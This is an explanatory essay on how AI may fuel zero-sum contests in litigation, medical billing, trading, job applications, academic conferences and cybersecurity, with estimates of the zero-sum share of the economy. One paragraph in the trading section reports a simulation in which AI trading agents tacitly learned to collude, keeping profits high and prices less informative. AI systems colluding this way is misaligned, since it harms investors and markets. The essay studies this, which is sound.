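Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, and it was concentrated in cases that mainly require a clear written account of what happened, such as civil rights suits. The share barely changed in patent and securities cases.

Everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, so Shah and Levy have no unaffected comparison group and don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. They ran a sample of complaints through an AI-text detector, which flagged 1 of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that makes legal AI benchmarks, used prisoners as a comparison group. From 2022 to 2025, self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more among other litigants than among prisoners, or 5.7 points after allowing for earlier trends.

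Cases in which every party has a lawyer now also generate 23% more entries, yet Shah and Levy find that unrepresented cases end no sooner and in much the same ways as before. This looks like the cancellation that contest theory predicts, but it doesn't show that the parties have spent all their savings on more litigation. In a Tullock contest, halving the cost of a motion would double the number of motions, so a 23% increase would use up the whole saving only if AI had cut the cost of each entry by less than about a fifth. In *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, Colbert (2026) reports seeing filings also get longer while working at a firm that represents defendants, so the true increase in effort may be larger.

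The courts don't share in the saving. A judge still has to deal with each motion, and by mid-2025 cases with unrepresented litigants were producing 158% more early docket entries per court than before AI. Congress last comprehensively increased the number of district judges in 1990, and current guidance bars federal judges from drafting opinions with AI. Cases are not yet taking longer, but Shah and Levy expect that courts won't be able to keep up if the volume keeps growing. They describe a possible arms race in which both sides file more and courts resolve no more disputes.

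Clients haven't seen lower prices so far. The 100 highest-earning American law firms increased their revenue by 13% in 2025. In a sample of 50 of them, hours barely grew, while hourly rates rose by about 9%. Household spending on legal services was 12% above its earlier trend after inflation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clients may be moving routine work to cheaper firms, which leaves the expensive firms with the clients who care least about price. That could explain the higher rates without an arms race. The shift to cheaper firms began before generative AI, and midsize firms did report about 5% more hours in late 2025.

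Most of this evidence also predates the AI of late 2026. On a test of complex legal work, the best system met every requirement on 7% of tasks in May 2026 and 25% in October.

### Rich and poor litigants

AI may help people who used to face a lawyer alone, even if its benefits cancel out when two large companies both use it. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes Zhong, a Google manager who speaks English as a second language and used AI to sue alongside his son, calling it "a game changer". If the New Jersey results carry over, a person without a lawyer stands to gain a lot from AI that is as good as one.

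AI hasn't yet helped most people much in court. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) checked complaints from people without lawyers for signs of AI writing, such as even sentence lengths and words that chatbots favour. Complaints with strong signs cited more law, but judges dismissed 61% of them, compared with 54% of the others. Plaintiffs who filed these complaints won no more often than other plaintiffs, but too few cases reached a clear judgment to rule out a moderate difference.

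AI may have helped people file weak cases that they would otherwise have dropped, so the gap in dismissal rates doesn't show that it made good cases worse. The gap is also consistent with Shah and Levy's finding that outcomes have hardly changed. AI accounted for roughly one in seven of the freely written complaints that Cohen-Sasson studied, so a gap of 7.5 points would raise the overall dismissal rate by only about one point.

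Cohen-Sasson calls this access to drafting rather than access to justice, but notes that more people can win even if the win rate stays the same. Shah and Levy's settlement figures support this. Among unrepresented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Presumably some of those plaintiffs deserved the money, and some defendants paid because fighting would have cost more.

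Cheaper legal work could also reduce settlements paid only to avoid the cost of a defence. Suppose a shop faces a baseless claim that would cost $20,000 to fight. It might pay $10,000 to settle. If AI cuts the cost of its defence to $2,000, it has no reason to settle for more than $2,000. Abramowicz expects such payments to fall and more cases to go to trial if legal work becomes much cheaper. But baseless claims would also be cheaper to file, so the shop might face ten small ones instead of one large one.

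The poorest litigants haven't driven the increase. Courts let people who can't afford the filing fee apply for a waiver, and Cohen-Sasson found that the share of unrepresented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42% to 36%. But unrepresented plaintiffs filed 55% more cases per quarter, which implies that the number with waivers still rose by about 30%.

Defendants in debt cases may have the most to gain. More than 70% of people sued by debt collectors lose because they never reply, even though many of the suits have no merit and replying isn't complicated. An AI that filled in the reply form would give legal help to people who have none, rather than adding to the help of those who already have plenty. The federal figures leave out most debt cases, because state courts hear them. Rules against practising law without a licence are an obstacle. In New York, the charity Upsolve wanted to train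 volunteers to help people with the form, but an appeals court overturned an order protecting it from prosecution.

Employers see the same trend as a cost. Employment suits by people without lawyers rose by 49% in 2025, according to a count by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers (Strom, 2026, *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*). Part of the extra defence spending arises because more workers are getting their claims heard. Contest theory predicts this increase, since evenly matched opponents spend more than unequal ones.

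### Changing the rules

A court or a contract can limit both sides' legal spending at once. Some union contracts already send certain grievances to fast arbitration that usually bans lawyers. Gordon Tullock preferred the trials of continental Europe, where the judge leads the investigation and the parties have less to spend money on. Such trials save resources, but society gains overall only if judges find the facts about as well as two opposing lawyers would.

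American judges can borrow parts of this system without new laws. They can appoint one neutral expert, paid by both sides, to reduce the need for rival experts. They can also appoint a special master, a neutral supervisor of discovery who could refuse a demand for ten years of emails. Curl and colleagues list both options, along with AI arbitration for people who prefer a quick decision to a long wait for a judge. A consumer might freely choose arbitration, but companies often impose it in contracts that customers can't negotiate.

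Other proposals would help courts keep up with the filings. Shah and Levy suggest letting judges use AI, and sending simple cases to magistrate judges or a new lower court. Hiring enough judges would be expensive. Law professor Yonathan Arbel roughly estimates that AI will increase litigation two to five times, and calculates that spending the entire civil legal aid budget of $2.7 billion on federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30%. Faster courts would also attract more lawsuits, though this is good if the new cases deserve a hearing.

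A third approach makes legal help easier to get. Seven states have created licences that let people who aren't lawyers provide some legal services. Arizona now lets people who aren't lawyers own law firms, and the number of businesses authorised under its new rules grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. These reforms suit legal work that has no opposing side and people who have no help now. They would do little to restrain two companies that can already afford all the lawyers they want.

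### Medical billing

American hospitals and insurers compete in a similar way over every bill. After a patient leaves, the hospital turns the medical record into codes for each diagnosis and treatment. Complications often put the patient in a category with a higher payment. The insurer checks the codes and can refuse to pay, and the hospital can appeal. Hospitals use AI to find diagnoses in the record and write appeals, and insurers use it to look for claims to reject.

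The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers, says hospitals' use of AI in medical coding helped add $942 million to its members' costs between 2023 and 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that about 70% of this came from secondary diagnoses, which are conditions other than the patient's main problem. One example is anaemia after bowel surgery, which software can sometimes identify from a single blood test. The association found no matching change in the care patients received.

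The American Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade group, rejects the analysis, saying it lacks context. Companies that sell the software say it corrects years of incomplete records, according to LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. The insurers' evidence can't rule this out, because if doctors were already treating the anaemia but not recording it, better software would add a diagnosis and leave the treatment unchanged, which is what the insurers observed. Razia Hashmi, an executive at the insurers' association, concedes that there may be "an element of correct coding", but thinks inflated coding is more likely because similar hospitals with similar patients have diverged, according to Muoio (2026), in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*. Independent doctors could settle much of the dispute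 by reviewing a random sample of the records.

Whoever is right, the $942 million is mainly a transfer to hospitals from insurers, and eventually from people who pay premiums. It is also small beside American health spending of about $5 trillion a year. The contest uses up resources on both sides (coders, reviewers, software and doctors' time), which the insurers' estimate doesn't measure. The estimate also doesn't show which side is ahead overall. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) contrasts the insurers' study with hospitals' complaints that insurers have the advantage.

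Hospitals may also end up competing with one another. Suppose an insurer pays $12,000 for a simple stay and $15,000 for a complicated one, and hospitals code 30% of stays as complicated. The average payment is $12,900. AI then raises the share to 40% at most hospitals, and their average payment to $13,200. If the insurer cuts all its rates by 2.3% to bring that average back to $12,900, the hospitals with AI receive the same amount per stay as before but also have to pay for the software. A hospital that still codes 30% as complicated loses about $290 per stay, so it will probably buy the software too.

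## Trading, job applications and computer security

Trading firms are in much the same position as those hospitals, because each firm buys faster equipment largely to keep up with the others. Economists have measured this race unusually well, and it is one of the clearest cases of work that earns money but adds almost nothing to the economy. AI affects job applications and computer security differently from trading, because an applicant's effort can stop helping at all, and a defender can fix a security flaw permanently.

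### News a moment early

The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained the problem in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971). Suppose the government will announce a poor harvest at nine o'clock, which will raise the price of wheat from $5 to $6 a bushel. A trader who learns this a minute early can buy 10,000 bushels from a farmer at $5 and gain $10,000. The farmer loses the same amount, and there is no more wheat than before. The trader and others like him would still each pay up to $10,000 for the early news.

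Hirshleifer called this foreknowledge, meaning information that everyone will soon have anyway. A discovery, by contrast, is something nobody would know unless someone did the work. Foreknowledge can also be useful if it comes early enough. Bakeries that hear about the harvest months ahead can order grain from abroad, but a minute's notice is too short for anyone to change their plans.

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015) studied how trading firms race to act on price changes before their rivals. A futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York both track the same index of American shares, so their prices should move together. When the Chicago price jumps, the fund's old price stays on offer in New York for a few milliseconds, and the first firm to trade at that price makes a profit. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in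 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the median profit hardly changed. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut the round-trip time for data by 3 milliseconds.

Everyone got faster, but the prize stayed the same, as in a Tullock contest. In Budish and colleagues' model, firms keep joining the race until their total spending on speed equals the prize. Ordinary investors pay for this, because a firm that offers shares at a posted price charges everyone slightly more to cover its losses when rivals sometimes buy the shares before it can update the price.

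Ordinary market data leave out the losers' failed attempts, so they don't show how often such races happen. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's record of every message it received over 43 trading days in 2015. They found about one race a minute in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They made up about 20% of all trading by value, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

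The average race was worth about half of the smallest amount by which the price can change. Together, the races cost investors about 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that around $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets, or about 0.004% of world GDP. That leaves out bonds, currencies and futures, but even a total ten times higher would be too small to have much effect on economic growth.

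### What traders add

Trading is also useful. It lets people sell shares quickly when they need money, and accurate prices help investors put money into good companies rather than bad ones. Computers have made shares easier to trade. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld studied the New York Stock Exchange's gradual introduction of automatic price quotes in 2003, and found that more computerised trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for large companies' shares. The first computers in a market can therefore benefit traders in general, while equipment that saves a few millionths of a second mostly helps one trader get ahead of another.

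Large language models are far too slow for races this short, so their main use in trading is analysis. Suppose an AI system reads a bakery chain's accounts and works out that its new factory is losing money. If the chain was going to announce this in an hour, the trader who owns the system has only learned it an hour early. If nobody else would have noticed for two years, the trader's selling lowers the share price sooner, which may stop investors from paying for a second bad factory. The same software can do either, so the amount traders spend on AI doesn't show how much of it is wasteful.

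AI traders could also make prices less accurate. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated well-informed traders that learn by trial and error. Without communicating, the programs learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which kept their profits high and left more of their information out of the price. People in laboratory contests often hold back in a similar way when they can talk to each other. But here other investors lose, because prices are less informative and trading costs more. The programs were much simpler than today's AI agents, so the result shows that such collusion is possible but not how common it will be.

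### Cover letters

A faster trader still makes money when computers are cheap. But a cover letter can become worthless, because it helps only if employers think it reveals something about the applicant.

Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this in *Making Talk Cheap*, using data from Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs. The data covered 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small programming jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored each application letter from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it addressed the job. Letters copied from the applicant's own earlier ones got no credit for addressing the job. The website also recorded how long most applicants took between opening the job description and applying.

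Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, applicants spent an average of about a minute and a half on a letter. Those who took longer wrote more closely tailored letters and were more likely to complete the job successfully if hired. Each extra point on the scale helped an applicant about as much as asking for $9 less. By the spring and summer of 2024, the average score had risen by 45%, but an extra point helped only about as much as asking for $3 less, and it no longer predicted whether the applicant would do the job well. Among letters written with the website's own AI tool, those with higher scores had taken less time.

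Frankel and Kartik's result that waste stays the same when signals become easier to produce doesn't apply here. It assumes that able people keep their relative advantage, but anyone with the tool could produce a closely tailored letter in seconds.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated what would happen if cover letters carried no information. In their simulation, the most able fifth of workers are hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers can't easily replace the letters, because what else they see about an applicant, such as past ratings, explains only about 3% of the differences in ability. More able workers also tend to charge more, so they are hired less often when employers choose mainly on price.

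In the simulation, removing the letters lowers the combined gain to workers and employers by about 1%, even after counting the time saved. The information in the letters was therefore worth slightly more than the effort that went into them. Although the overall loss is small, removing the letters greatly changes who gets the work.

### Reputation takes over

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied what happened on the same website when it introduced its AI writing tool in April 2023. They analyzed 5.8 million applications for jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from three months before the launch to five months after. Only people with certain paid memberships could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had used it.

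The tool made letters much more closely tailored, especially for people who had previously sent generic ones. But the link between tailoring and hearing back from an employer weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and getting a job offer disappeared. Even among letters written without the tool, the link with hearing back weakened by 36%. A careful letter that took ten minutes to write now helped an applicant less, because other people could produce similar letters with one click.

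Employers relied more on reputation instead, and the link between an applicant's reputation score and hearing back became 22% stronger. Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs were filled or completed, or in how much they paid, whereas wages fell by 5% in Galdin and Silbert's simulation. The two results are compatible because applicants used the tool for only 17% of letters after its launch and tailored letters still had some value, while the simulation removes that value entirely.

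Most employers don't have a page of customer reviews for each applicant, and people looking for their first job have no record to show. *AI时代的劳动力市场，还能正常运转吗？* (冷眸, 2026), an article for the Chinese website Huxiu, summarises a model of this problem by four researchers at Stanford and Cornell. In the model, employers rely more on experience as letters become less informative, and this most hurts people who would suit the job but have never done one like it.

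Newcomers can lose the chance to prove their ability when all letters look alike. Suppose a bakery would gain $4,000 from hiring a suitable newcomer, and a proper trial costs $1,000. When letters are informative, 40% of newcomers with good letters are suitable, so a trial is worth $1,600 to the bakery on average. Once all letters look alike, the bakery can't tell which newcomers are more likely to be suitable. If 20% of all newcomers are, a trial is worth only $800 and the bakery stops offering them. A suitable newcomer would also gain $3,000 from the job, so a trial is still worth $1,400 to the bakery and the newcomer combined, but the bakery pays the full $1,000.

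The Stanford and Cornell researchers find that a cheap test before the expensive one can help. Suppose a $50 baking test passes every suitable newcomer and a quarter of the others. Of 100 newcomers, 40 pass, and half of those are suitable, so a full trial of someone who passes is now worth $2,000 on average. The bakery earns $35,000 from testing all 100, after paying for the tests and trials. This works only if applicants can't get AI to do the test for them, which is easier to ensure with a baking test than with a writing exercise.

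AI can also increase the number of applications. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT's release and 63 afterwards, while the share of jobs that employers filled barely changed. So the average application's chance of success fell by more than half, though other changes in the market may explain part of the increase in applications.

### Conference papers

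Scientists face a similar problem. A proof of a hard theorem used to be good evidence that its author understood the subject, but AI can now find the proof for someone who doesn't. This worries the organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the conference received about 800 papers a year in 2025 and 2026, and its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027.

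The committee changed the rules before the papers came in. Each author can submit at most five papers, which become public, and must provide a video to help reviewers judge whether the authors understand their papers. The conference's public list still reached 1,665 papers before the videos were due, or about 17 for each of the 99 committee members.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a talk of 20 to 30 minutes with an author visible on screen. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Someone who understands the proof might prepare the talk in an afternoon, while someone who doesn't might need weeks of study. A good signal needs this difference in effort, which AI has largely removed from written work.

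However, even honest authors would have to spend time making the videos. For 1,665 papers, the videos would run for about 700 hours, not counting preparation. Authors could also read out explanations written by AI, so the videos may also stop being informative. Answers to unexpected questions are harder to fake. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* proposes limited use of oral exams to select PhD students. It also predicts that credible recommendations will depend more on creative work that AI can't do and that supervisors can watch in progress.

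Other conferences limit submissions instead. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, allows each author up to 20 papers, or one if they have never published at a major AI conference. This limits reviewers' workload without requiring a new signal from authors, but like employers' greater reliance on reputation, it favours established people.

Competition for places at a conference is close to zero-sum because the programme has limited room, but the extra papers may still be valuable. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, the computer scientist Feige (2026) observes that work done almost entirely by AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at major conferences. A correct theorem is useful even if its author can't explain it.

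### Attackers and defenders

Employers can ignore cover letters once AI makes them uninformative, but a company can't ignore someone trying to break into its computers. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) uses a version of the Tullock contest to model an attacker and a defender who both invest in AI.

Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of breaking into a bakery's systems when neither side has AI. The bakery's defensive AI cuts this to 6%. If the attacker then gets AI that makes attacks twice as strong, the chance rises to 11%. If the attacker also uses that AI to evade half of the bakery's new defences, the chance rises to 17%. Bono calls the defences' loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount. The more defensive AI a company has installed, the more an attacker gains by learning to evade it.

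Equal improvements in attack and defence can cancel out here too. In Bono's equations, if the price of defence falls to a quarter and the defender adjusts its spending, the chance of a break-in halves. If attacks also become four times as effective relative to defences, the chance returns to its original level.

Bono's arms-race ratio compares what each side achieves with slightly more AI. It divides the amount by which an extra unit of the attacker's AI raises the chance of a break-in by the amount by which an extra unit of the defender's AI lowers it. Above 1, the extra unit helps the attacker more. Before either side has invested, and if a fixed security team has to divide its attention among N possible ways in, the ratio is

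αN / (δs[1 + γ(N − 1)])

Here α is how much AI strengthens attacks at first, δ is how effective defensive AI is, and s is the team's capacity to deal with warning signs. Finally, γ is how much a warning in one place helps in another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a warning in that other place would). The table sets α to 1 and the product δs to 2.

| Possible ways in | Warnings help only where they occur (γ = 0) | Warnings help a little elsewhere (γ = 0.2) | Warnings help everywhere (γ = 1) |
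|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

When an attacker has 100 ways in and warnings aren't shared, a little more AI helps the attacker 50 times as much as the defender. If a suspicious login on one machine immediately helps protect all the others, the number of machines no longer matters. Even weak sharing removes most of the attacker's advantage. Automation also helps the defender if it lets a security team watch more systems without giving each one less attention.

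The ratio rises as the defender invests more, because the attacker has more to evade. Bono proves that, under certain conditions, the two sides settle at steady levels of investment, though both may still spend heavily every year. The model is purely theoretical, so it can't show whether attackers or defenders are ahead in practice.

Private defence can also send attackers elsewhere. If the bakery becomes hard to attack, a criminal may choose the greengrocer instead, who then has to buy the same protection. But if the bakery reports how the criminal tried to get in, both shops can watch for the same method. Bono therefore argues, though not as a formal result, that companies spend too much on making themselves harder to attack and too little on sharing what they learn about attacks.

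### Whether defenders can run out of flaws

Many attacks exploit flaws in software, and once every user has installed the fix for a flaw, attackers can no longer use it. A lawyer's good argument, by contrast, doesn't prevent the next lawsuit. If AI could find every serious flaw in a program that nobody was changing, defenders could eventually win.

Most programs change, though. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and its developers fix half of the existing ones each year. The table shows how many would remain in the long run, counting each year's new flaws.

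| What happens | New flaws per year | Share of existing flaws fixed per year | Flaws in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody adds code | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Developers keep adding code | 20 | 50% | 40 |
| AI triples the new flaws and speeds up repairs | 60 | 75% | 80 |
| The same, but AI also catches 90% of new flaws before release | 6 | 75% | 8 |

Better repairs don't help if AI also produces mistakes faster. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, releases rose much less than coding activity, which makes a large increase in new flaws less likely than one would expect from the coding figures. The last row matters most because a company can check its code before anyone else sees it, while an attacker usually has to wait for the release.

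Flaws in software that is already in use are harder to deal with. Suppose security researchers use AI to find a critical flaw in a programming language that millions of websites rely on, and the language's developers publish an urgent fix. Websites that install the fix are permanently safe from that flaw, so attackers can't use their own AI to undo that protection.

But the published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI can help them exploit it before everyone has updated. Defenders need time to check that a fix doesn't break anything, while attackers can try again if an attack fails. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly millions of website owners install fixes, as well as how quickly researchers find flaws.

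Some attacks don't need a flaw in the software. A criminal can trick an employee into giving away a password, and there is no fixed list of tricks for defenders to work through. Better login systems can make a stolen password less useful, but attackers and defenders could keep competing in this way even if all the code were perfect.

### How the races could end

The three races differ in several ways that affect how much AI is likely to waste.

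| | Speed trading | Job applications | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | Profit from out-of-date prices | A job that someone usually gets anyway | Money, data or control of a system |
| Role of luck | Small, since the fastest firm usually wins | Large, and larger once letters lose their meaning | Large, since one overlooked flaw may be enough |
| Entry | Difficult, with six firms dominant in London | Easy, and AI makes it easier | Increasingly easy for attackers |
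| What could end the race | A change in the exchange's rules | Employers ignoring the signal | Repairs that outpace new flaws |

A trading firm can't safely stop buying faster equipment while its rivals continue, but an exchange can make the equipment nearly useless. Budish and colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with auctions held perhaps ten times a second. Orders that arrived within the same tenth of a second would be treated as simultaneous, so firms would have to compete on price instead of speed. Accurate prices would reach the market at most a fraction of a second later.

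The contest over cover letters needs no such rule, because employers can stop giving the letters weight. This frees applicants' time, but employers still want to know who is able, so they will probably start a new contest with a test or a trial. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much time and money the test takes and how much it reveals. Some trials also produce something useful, such as bread that a bakery can sell.

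No rule will make criminals stop attacking, so defenders have to make attacks unprofitable. A software company that removes a flaw before release protects all of its customers at once, without any of them having to outspend the others. But customers bear much of the damage from flaws the company misses, so it may check its code less than it should, even when AI makes checking cheap.

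## How large the zero-sum share is

Legal services and advertising each make up less than 2% of GDP, and races between high-speed traders make up far less. Economists who try to estimate zero-sum activity across a whole economy get much larger shares, often around a quarter.

Wallis and North (1986) made the broadest count in *Measuring the Transaction Sector in the American Economy, 1870-1970*, adding up what Americans spent on making exchanges, as opposed to making things. Laband and Sophocleus (1992), in *An Estimate of Resource Expenditures on Transfer Activity in the United States*, counted what people spent in 1985 on taking wealth from one another by means other than trade or charity, or on preventing this. In 1995 Deirdre McCloskey and Arjo Klamer estimated how much of Americans' work consists of persuasion, and Antioch later updated their calculation in *Revisiting McCloskey and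 Klamer after a quarter of a century*. Turner, in *We're living in the age of the zero-sum economy*, gives no total, but cites the size of management, finance and business services as a sign that zero-sum work has grown.

| What the estimate counts | Year | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making and enforcing exchanges | 1870 and 1970 | Adds pay in "transaction" jobs to all spending on trade, finance, property, police and defence | 26% of GNP in 1870, 55% in 1970 |
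| Taking wealth from others, or guarding it | 1985 | Adds up spending by category | Nearly $1 trillion, when GNP was just over $4 trillion |
| Persuasion | 1993 | Guesses how much of each occupation's work is persuasion | 26% of employment |
| Management and administration | Published 2018 | Counts jobs and pay | 17.6% of US jobs, 30% of pay |
| Finance and business services | 20 years to 2018 | Counts jobs and output | Jobs up from 15% to 18%, output up from 20% to 24% |

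GNP, or gross national product, is an older measure that is close to GDP for the United States.

### What the large figures include

These figures can't be added together, because the same people appear in several rows. A company lawyer, for example, helps make exchanges, persuades people and guards the company's wealth. Even excluding management, the latest figures total about 130% of the economy.

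Wallis and North's figure is the largest because it covers so much useful work. It counts the estate agent and the lawyer in a house sale but not the builder. In a car factory, it counts the clerks, buyers, managers and foremen but not the assembly workers. It counts shops and wholesalers in full. Wallis and North write that "none of our transaction services are unproductive", since people pay for them only when they expect the exchange to be worth it.

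More spending on transactions can make goods cheaper. The economist Lance Davis gave an example in a comment on Wallis and North. Suppose manufacturers have to make two units for every one they sell, to keep enough in stock. If a unit costs $1 to make, each sale costs $2. Then a wholesaler starts holding stock for all of them, so they need to make only one unit per sale, and charges 50 cents a unit. Transactions now account for a third of the cost instead of none, but the total has fallen to $1.50.

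The persuasion estimate depends on guesses about how much of each job is persuasion. McCloskey and Klamer counted all of lawyers' work as persuasion, 75% of the work of managers, salespeople and teachers, and half the work of nurses and similar health workers. Managers and salespeople account for nearly two-thirds of the estimate. If managers spent 25% of their time persuading people instead of 75%, the estimate would fall from 26% of employment to 20%. Much persuasion also takes nothing from anyone, as when a foreman talks a builder into wearing a harness.

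The transfer estimate looks most like a measure of waste. *The social cost of rent-seeking* (Laband and Sophocleus, 1988) was a first attempt at such a figure. The journal's editor added a note calling the weaknesses of the approach "obvious", but could not think of a better one. In a later book, Laband and George McClintock estimated the cost at $549 billion in 1997, or about 6% of GDP, compared with nearly a quarter of GNP in the 1985 estimate. That share could hardly have fallen by three-quarters in 12 years, so the two studies must have counted very different things.

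The economist Edgar Browning, who reviewed the book for the Independent Institute, objected that most of the costs were not wasteful. They included $154 billion for national defence, $72 billion for security at companies and institutions, and $33 billion for police. Browning thought that defence and police probably do more good than anything else governments pay for. Buying locks is also cheaper than having the police guard every home around the clock. Only the $7.5 billion spent on lobbying looked to him like rent-seeking in Tullock's sense.

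Browning is right about the locks. A bakery that couldn't lock its doors might not buy an oven, so the lock helps to produce bread. But lobbying alone is too narrow a measure of zero-sum work, because it leaves out lawsuits, where opposing lawyers' efforts often cancel out. Adding the book's figure of $92 billion for tort cases, which are mostly claims for injury or damage, brings the total to a little over 1% of GDP in 1997.

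### Spillovers by profession

Another approach is to ask how each dollar people earn affects everyone else. In *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2015) collected estimates of these spillovers for 11 skilled professions and combined them with American incomes in 2005. A spillover of 0 per dollar earned means people in a profession earn exactly what they add. A purely redistributive job would have a spillover of −1, because every dollar the worker earned would cost someone else a dollar.

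| Profession | Share of US income | Spillover per dollar earned | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.3% | −0.33 | Extra fees that investors pay to try to beat the market |
| Law | 2.1% | −0.10 | Comparison of countries with more and fewer lawyers |
| Engineering | 3.9% | 0.15 | The same comparison for engineers |
| Teaching | 3.2% | 2.28 | Pupils' higher earnings later in life |
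| Research | 1.8% | 9.28 | What people would pay for the extra years of life that medical research provides |

By these figures, a dollar earned in finance adds 67 cents to the total, and a dollar earned in law adds 90 cents. Both professions would therefore be mostly productive.

The scores are net figures, so they don't show how lawyers or traders divide their time. If 40% of legal work only moved money around, and the rest created benefits for outsiders worth 30 cents per dollar of lawyers' total pay, law would still score −0.10.

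These estimates are also averages, while AI would mostly add to what people already do. Suppose the first two-thirds of financial work scores 0 and the last third scores −1 because it only shifts money between investors. The average is −0.33, but the last dollar earned scores −1. Finance may be something like this. Lockwood and colleagues treat all the extra fees as a loss because share and bond prices predict companies' earnings no better than in 1960, even though the financial industry is now much larger. This suggests that the growth didn't make prices more accurate, but it doesn't suggest that the industry was useless to begin with.

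The other inputs are no more certain. The legal figure comes from a study of how law affects countries' growth. Lockwood and colleagues cautiously treat that effect as a one-time loss of income, but if the damage built up year after year, it would be much larger. For the research figure, they credit all professors and scientists with the value of medical research alone. Two other estimates would lower that figure from 9.28 to 3.0 or 1.5.

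Managers matter most to the estimate because they earn 12.9% of all income. Lockwood and colleagues give them a score of 0, based on evidence that chief executives' pay reflects their skill. Another study implies that managers take 7.7% of national income from other people, a score of −0.60. Both figures come from research on chief executives, and most managers are much less senior.

Sales, property and medicine also score 0, but only because the authors found no usable estimates. They assumed that people would normally bargain away large spillovers, as Coase suggested. This seems optimistic for harms spread over thousands of people, since bargains often fail even between two parties.

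Lockwood and colleagues call their inputs "highly uncertain extrapolations". *Which professions are paid too much given their value to society?*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a version of their work from five months later. In that version, the estimated benefit from research had risen from 16.7% of national income to 20.5%, an increase more than twice as large as the whole estimated loss from finance and law. The article says the estimates should not be taken literally and are more likely too large than too small.

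Newer evidence suggests that high earners as a group raise other people's incomes on balance. Kleven (2025), in *Externalities and the Taxation of Top Earners*, uses a study of wealthy Swedish entrepreneurs who left the country because of a wealth tax. Some of their firms closed, and the economy shrank slightly. Kleven infers that when top earners' income rises by 1%, everyone else's rises by about 0.11%. In the United States, where the top 1% receive about a fifth of all income, each extra dollar they earn would then raise other people's combined income by about 44 cents. But this is a single study, and people who own firms may affect others very differently from lawyers and traders.

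### Where talented people go

The profession figures also bear on an older worry that zero-sum work attracts the people who could do the most good elsewhere. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, argued that the most able people go where they can use their ability on the largest scale. They can do that by starting companies that make thousands of other workers more productive, or by rent-seeking, which can take from thousands of people and give others less reason to produce.

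Murphy and colleagues found that countries with a higher proportion of engineering students grew faster, while those with a higher proportion of law students grew more slowly. This fits their theory, but causation could run the other way. A stagnant economy offers few jobs to engineers, so ambitious students may study law instead.

In the United States, finance pays exceptional people more than engineering does. Median incomes in 2005 were similar, at $85,000 in finance and $73,000 in engineering. But the top 1% in finance made at least $2.1 million, compared with $452,000 in engineering.

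Someone might choose between a finance job that pays $100,000 and a research job that pays $50,000. At the scores in the table, the finance job would add $67,000 to the total and the research job would add $514,000, or $125,000 at the lowest estimate for research. The real gain from choosing research is probably smaller, because one more researcher is likely to discover less than the average one.

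Income tax does little to change such choices, because a trader and a surgeon who earn the same amount pay the same rate. Lockwood and colleagues calculate that finance would employ 5.7% of skilled workers with no income tax and 5.3% with the best possible one. In their model, subsidising research raises welfare more than 40 times as much as that tax does.

### From professions to national income

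Multiplying a profession's spillover by its share of income gives its effect on the whole economy. Finance costs others 1.4% of national income (0.33 × 4.3%) and law costs them 0.2%, for a total of 1.6%. The table shows how this total changes with other assumptions. Sales earns 3.3% of national income and property earns 1.0%.

| What counts as zero-sum | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| The estimated net losses from finance and law | 1.6% |
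| A third of finance, half of law, sales and property, and a quarter of management | About 8% |
| The estimated net losses from finance and law, plus the harmful estimate for management | 9.3% |
| Everything that people in finance, law, management, sales and property earn | 23.6% |

Only the last row comes close to the one-quarter estimates, and it assumes that managers never do any useful planning and that salespeople never tell customers about anything worth buying.

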